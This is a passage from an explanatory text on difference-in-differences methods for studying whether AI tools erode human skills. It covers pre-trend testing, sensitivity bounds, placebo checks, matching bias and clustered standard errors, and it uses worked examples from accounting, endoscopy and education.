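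Researchers commonly accept parallel trends if no pre-treatment estimate differs from zero by more than its margin of error. Roth (2022) shows in *Pretest with Caution* that this test often misses trends that bias the results, and that results that pass it can be more biased than results reported without testing.

Suppose the tool has no effect, and the adopting office loses 2 points a year relative to the other office for unrelated reasons. The study has one earlier year to check, and each estimate has a margin of error of 2 points either way. The estimate for the earlier year averages +2, so the check detects the trend only about half the time. The estimate for the first year after adoption averages −2, so about half of such studies would find a statistically significant loss of skill that the tool did not cause, compared with 5 per cent under a sound method. After two years the false loss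 averages 4 points, and nearly every study would find a significant loss.

Studies that pass the pre-trend test overstate the loss more, on average, than studies as a whole. A study is more likely to pass if the adopting office happened to do unusually well on the last skills test before it got the tool, because this good luck hides the earlier decline. It also makes the later fall look larger. If luck is equally large on every skills test, the false loss after one year averages about 2.4 points among studies that pass, compared with 2 points among all studies.

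Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots published in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, and could reanalyse 12 of them. For each, he calculated how steep a steady drift would have to be for the usual test to detect it half the time. In the worst case, a drift of that size biased the estimate by more than the effect the paper had reported, and a 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect only 24 per cent of the time. With a drift steep enough for the test to detect 80 per cent of the time, the interval missed the true effect more than half the time in 10 of the 12 papers.

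Passing the test increased the bias in the average effect in 10 of the 12 papers, by up to 48 per cent. For the effect in the first period after adoption, the bias could double. These figures assume that the groups drift apart at a steady rate. If they were separating at an increasing rate, the test would miss even more. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

The test's effect on published results depends on how many studies have drift. Suppose there are 200 studies of tools that have no effect, and 100 of them have the 2-point drift. If journals published all 200, the average false loss would be 1 point. If journals published only the studies that passed the test, they would exclude about 50 of the drifting studies and 5 of the sound ones, and the average false loss in the remaining 145 would be about 0.8 points. But if 180 of the 200 had drift, the test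 would raise the average from 1.8 points to about 2.0.

Abadie and colleagues simulate studies, half of which drift, and conclude that researchers should still look at earlier trends. That advice seems right when an employer introduces a tool on a set date. When people choose the tool themselves, a larger share of studies may be biased, and requiring flat earlier scores may help less.

### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

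Researchers can allow parallel trends to fail by a limited amount instead of declaring that it holds or fails. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base the limit on how far the groups moved apart before adoption.

In the accounting firm, the largest change in the gap from one test to the next before adoption, L, was 1 point, between 2021 and 2022. Suppose that after adoption the gap would have changed by at most M × L from one test to the next without the tool, where M is a number the researcher chooses. M = 1 allows changes as large as the largest one before adoption. The true effect in the first year then lies between −3 − 1 = −4 and −3 + 1 = −2. With M = 3 the range is −6 to 0, so the data no longer show that the tool did any harm. Economists call this value of M the breakdown value. The conclusion that the tool did harm therefore holds only if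 the offices could not have drifted apart by 3 points in one year without it, which is three times the largest earlier change.

The range widens with time because the gap can change again every year. The table assumes that the estimated loss stays at 3 points.

| Years since adoption | Estimate | Range with M = 1 | Breakdown value of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 to −2 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 to −1 | 1.5 |
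| 3 | −3 | −6 to 0 | 1 |

The method is therefore least informative about the slow losses that matter most for experienced staff. A loss that grows by 2 points a year is easier to distinguish from drift, because its breakdown value stays at 2. With M = 1, a loss that grows by less than 1 point a year cannot be distinguished from drift, however long the firm waits.

Sampling error widens the range. If the estimate of −3 has a margin of error of 1.5 points either way, the first-year range of −4 to −2 becomes roughly −5.5 to −0.5, and the conclusion fails at about M = 1.5 instead of 3. The largest earlier change is also uncertain, because part of it may be chance variation in scores on the day of the test. Rambachan and Roth's method allows for both kinds of error.

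They illustrate it with a French tax cut for restaurants in July 2009. The usual test rejects parallel trends because restaurants' profits had already moved differently from those of other service firms between 2006 and 2007. With M = 1, the cut still raised profits in 2009 by between 7 and 36 per cent, and the breakdown value is about 2. How reassuring this is depends on judgement, because France was in a deep recession that year and restaurants may have suffered unusually large shocks. For the average effect over four years, the range with M = 1 includes zero.

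A rough version of the calculation is possible for the Chinese students. Before they adopted AI, their scores stayed within about 0.2 points of the never-adopters', so the gap changed by at most about 0.4 points in any month. Even if it had widened by 0.4 points every month after adoption, that would explain only 3.2 of the 20 points lost after eight months. It would have had to widen about six times as fast to explain the whole loss. But this assumes the month in which a student starts using a chatbot is like the months before it, which critics of the study doubt.

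### Extending an earlier trend

If the groups were already drifting apart steadily, researchers can assume that the drift would have continued at the same rate, as the ALEKS researchers did when they adjusted their study-time figures. Alternatively, they can assume that the rate would have changed by at most a small amount from one period to the next.

This can reverse a result, as Rambachan and Roth found when they re-examined a study of American laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. The ordinary estimate was that women who turned 18 fifteen years after such a law passed were less likely to have a job as adults. But among women who turned 18 before the laws, employment had already been falling from one cohort to the next, relative to other states. If that decline would have continued in a straight line without the laws, the laws appear to have raised women's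 employment. If its slope could have changed by 0.01 or more between consecutive cohorts, the data are compatible with no effect.

A straight-line trend fits skill growth poorly because people learn quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose trainees were gaining 4 points a year on other staff before they started using a chatbot, and would have gained only 2 the next year without it. If they gain 2 with the chatbot, it has not harmed their skills. But a researcher who extends the earlier trend would expect a gain of 4 and wrongly attribute a 2-point loss to the chatbot.

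### Placebo checks for studies of skill

Placebo checks, like the one on older men in Duflo's Indonesian study, can reveal that something other than the tool is moving the scores.

Researchers can pretend that the tool arrived earlier, using only data from before the real date so that the true effect does not influence the result. For the accountants, a false start in January 2022 gives −1 and one in January 2024 gives 0. This check can reveal steady drift and, if the false date falls in the same season as the real one, yearly patterns such as exam stress. It can't reveal a one-off event that coincided with the real date. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this check by moving the assumed date of Italy's ChatGPT ban a week earlier.

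In a related check, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* varies the assumed start of the effect on study time across the four quarters from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. Nobody knows exactly when students began to rely on chatbots. The effect kept its direction, and its size stayed within roughly 30 per cent. The result therefore does not depend on one start date, but this is not a placebo check, because ChatGPT was available in all four quarters.

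Researchers can also test a skill that the tool does not touch. Detection software marks polyps but does not steer the camera, so it should not change how often an endoscopist reaches the far end of the bowel. If that rate fell along with the detection rate, tiredness or crowded schedules would be a likelier cause than lost skill at spotting polyps. If it held steady, general causes like these would look less likely, but detection could still have fallen because fewer patients had polyps. But if AI makes people put less effort into everything, the "untouched" skill will fall too, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the tool did not cause the decline. In ALEKS, the graph problems are already the comparison group, so they cannot also serve as an independent check.

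People without access to the tool provide a similar check. If staff who never had a licence also did worse on the later test, the test probably became harder. If their scores stayed flat, that is evidence against a change in the test, but it doesn't rule out something that affected only the people with access, such as a reorganisation of their department. The fifth-graders in ALEKS, whose study time did not change, are a partial example, though they differ from college students in much more than their access to chatbots.

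Comparing supervised with unsupervised tests, as the ALEKS study did, helps identify hidden help but does not reveal why supervised scores fell.

A placebo check is useful only if it could have failed. Chirikov's check on oral presentations had a margin of error wider than the main effect, so passing it meant little. Researchers should report whether a placebo estimate rules out an effect as large as the main one. They should also report every check they ran, because a sound study that runs ten independent checks at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one by luck.

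### When matching on past scores adds bias

When AI users and non-users start with different scores, comparing only people who started with the same score can create a bias where there was none, as the example of the strong and weak accountants showed. The size of the bias depends on how much of a score is luck.

Suppose the adopting office averages 70 and the comparison office 60, the tool has no effect, and nobody's skill changes. Within each office, half of the variation in scores comes from skill and half from luck on the day. Ordinary difference-in-differences correctly gives an effect of zero. If a researcher tries to make the groups more comparable by using only people who scored 65 before adoption, the estimate becomes biased. Those in the adopting office scored 5 points below their office's average, and half of that gap was bad luck, so they will average 67.5 next time. Those in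 the comparison office scored 5 points above their office's average and will fall back to 62.5. Regression to the mean therefore makes the tool appear to raise scores by 5 points.

If the tool had lowered scores by 3 points, the matched comparison would still show a gain of 2. Matching on the average of four earlier tests reduces this error because luck partly cancels out across the tests. The matched groups would then average 66 and 64 on the next test, a false gain of 2 points instead of 5.

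Matching people on every earlier score also removes the usual warning sign, because the earlier points on the event-study plot will be flat however much the groups really differ. Researchers should therefore leave at least one earlier test out of the matching. In the example with one matching test, the matched groups would differ by the same 5 points on any other earlier test, which would reveal the mistake.

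Matching on past scores is still the better choice when people adopted the tool because of those scores, so researchers need to know why people adopted it. Matching on fixed traits such as age or years of experience does not create this problem, because luck on the day of the test does not affect them.

### Why ordinary margins of error are too small

All these checks rely on margins of error, which are often far too narrow in difference-in-differences studies. The usual formula treats every observation as independent, but one student's 30 monthly exam scores are related, and colonoscopies at one hospital share its scanners, staff shortages and pool of patients. If such shared conditions account for just 1 per cent of the variation in whether a colonoscopy finds an adenoma, then with 500 colonoscopies at each hospital, the true margin of error on a hospital's detection rate is about 2.4 times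 as wide as the usual formula gives.

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested how often the method finds effects that don't exist. Using survey data on the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999, they picked 25 states at random, pretended that those states had passed a law in a random year between 1985 and 1995, and estimated the law's effect on wages. They repeated this hundreds of times. Because the laws were made up, only about 5 per cent of the estimates should have been statistically significant, but 67.5 per cent were.

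Allowing for the economic conditions shared by women in the same state and year lowered the false-positive rate only to 44 per cent. Most of the remaining false positives arose because wages are persistent. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next year too, so 21 years of data contain much less information than 21 independent comparisons. When the invented laws switched on and off at random from year to year, the false-positive rate fell to 5 per cent. The false effects were typically about 2 per cent of wages, large enough for an economist to take seriously. Of 65 published papers with this potential problem, only five had tried to correct for it.

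The standard remedy is to cluster the standard errors by state, which means treating all the data from one state as a single block. A simpler remedy is to reduce each state's data to one average before the law and one after it.

| Number of states | False positives, usual formula | Clustered by state | One average before and one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 6% | 5% |
| 20 | 39% | 6% | 5% |
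| 10 | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| 6 | 38% | 12% | 7% |

Both remedies work well with 50 states, but clustering becomes less reliable as the number falls. Using two averages remains reliable but detects few real effects. When Bertrand and colleagues added a 2 per cent effect on wages, this method detected it 16 per cent of the time with 50 states and 6.5 per cent with ten, the latter barely above its false-positive rate.

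### Studies with few hospitals or firms

Many studies of AI and skill involve four hospitals or two offices rather than 50 states. The relevant sample size is the number of units that received the tool separately. If a hospital group gives software to whole hospitals, researchers cannot learn how much ordinary fluctuations differ between hospitals by adding more doctors from the same ones. The Chinese study is less exposed to this problem because it compared students in the same school, grade and month, so a shock to a whole school largely cancels out.

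Bertrand and colleagues also suggest a test that works with any number of units. Researchers recalculate the estimate for every possible combination of adopting sites and see how often the recalculated estimates are as large as the real one. The test remains valid in small studies, but it can't produce strong evidence from them. If two of four hospitals adopt, there are only six possible pairs, so even the most extreme result would turn up by chance one time in six. If six of twelve adopt, there are 924 combinations. The test also assumes that any combination of sites was equally likely to adopt, which is safest when researchers chose the order at random.

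A third approach, the wild bootstrap, keeps the sites as they are but randomly flips the sign of each site's unexplained ups and downs thousands of times to see how large an estimate chance alone could produce. Abadie and colleagues tested it on simulated data modelled on the divorce laws, with 48 states and 14 time points before the reform. Checking each point separately with clustered errors wrongly rejected 43 per cent of sound studies. Adjusting for the number of points lowered this to 15 per cent, and adding the wild bootstrap lowered it to 5 per cent. But the most reliable version detected only 31 per cent of the studies with real drift.

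Even a large study can rely on very few units for its estimates of periods far from adoption. South Dakota was the last state to change its divorce law, eight years after the previous one, so the estimates for the years furthest before a reform came from South Dakota alone. The clustered margins of error did not widen to reflect this. Only the earliest adopters have used an AI tool for several years, so the same can happen with estimates long after adoption. Abadie and colleagues advise combining such distant periods into one estimate, which is steadier but hides when a loss of skill began.

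None of these corrections can help with only one adopting office and one comparison office, because two offices are too few to estimate how much the gap between offices usually varies. The firm can only compare the 3-point fall with earlier changes in the gap, which never exceeded 1 point between tests in the four Decembers before the tool. The fall is unusual, but three earlier changes are too few to estimate how often one that large would happen without the tool.
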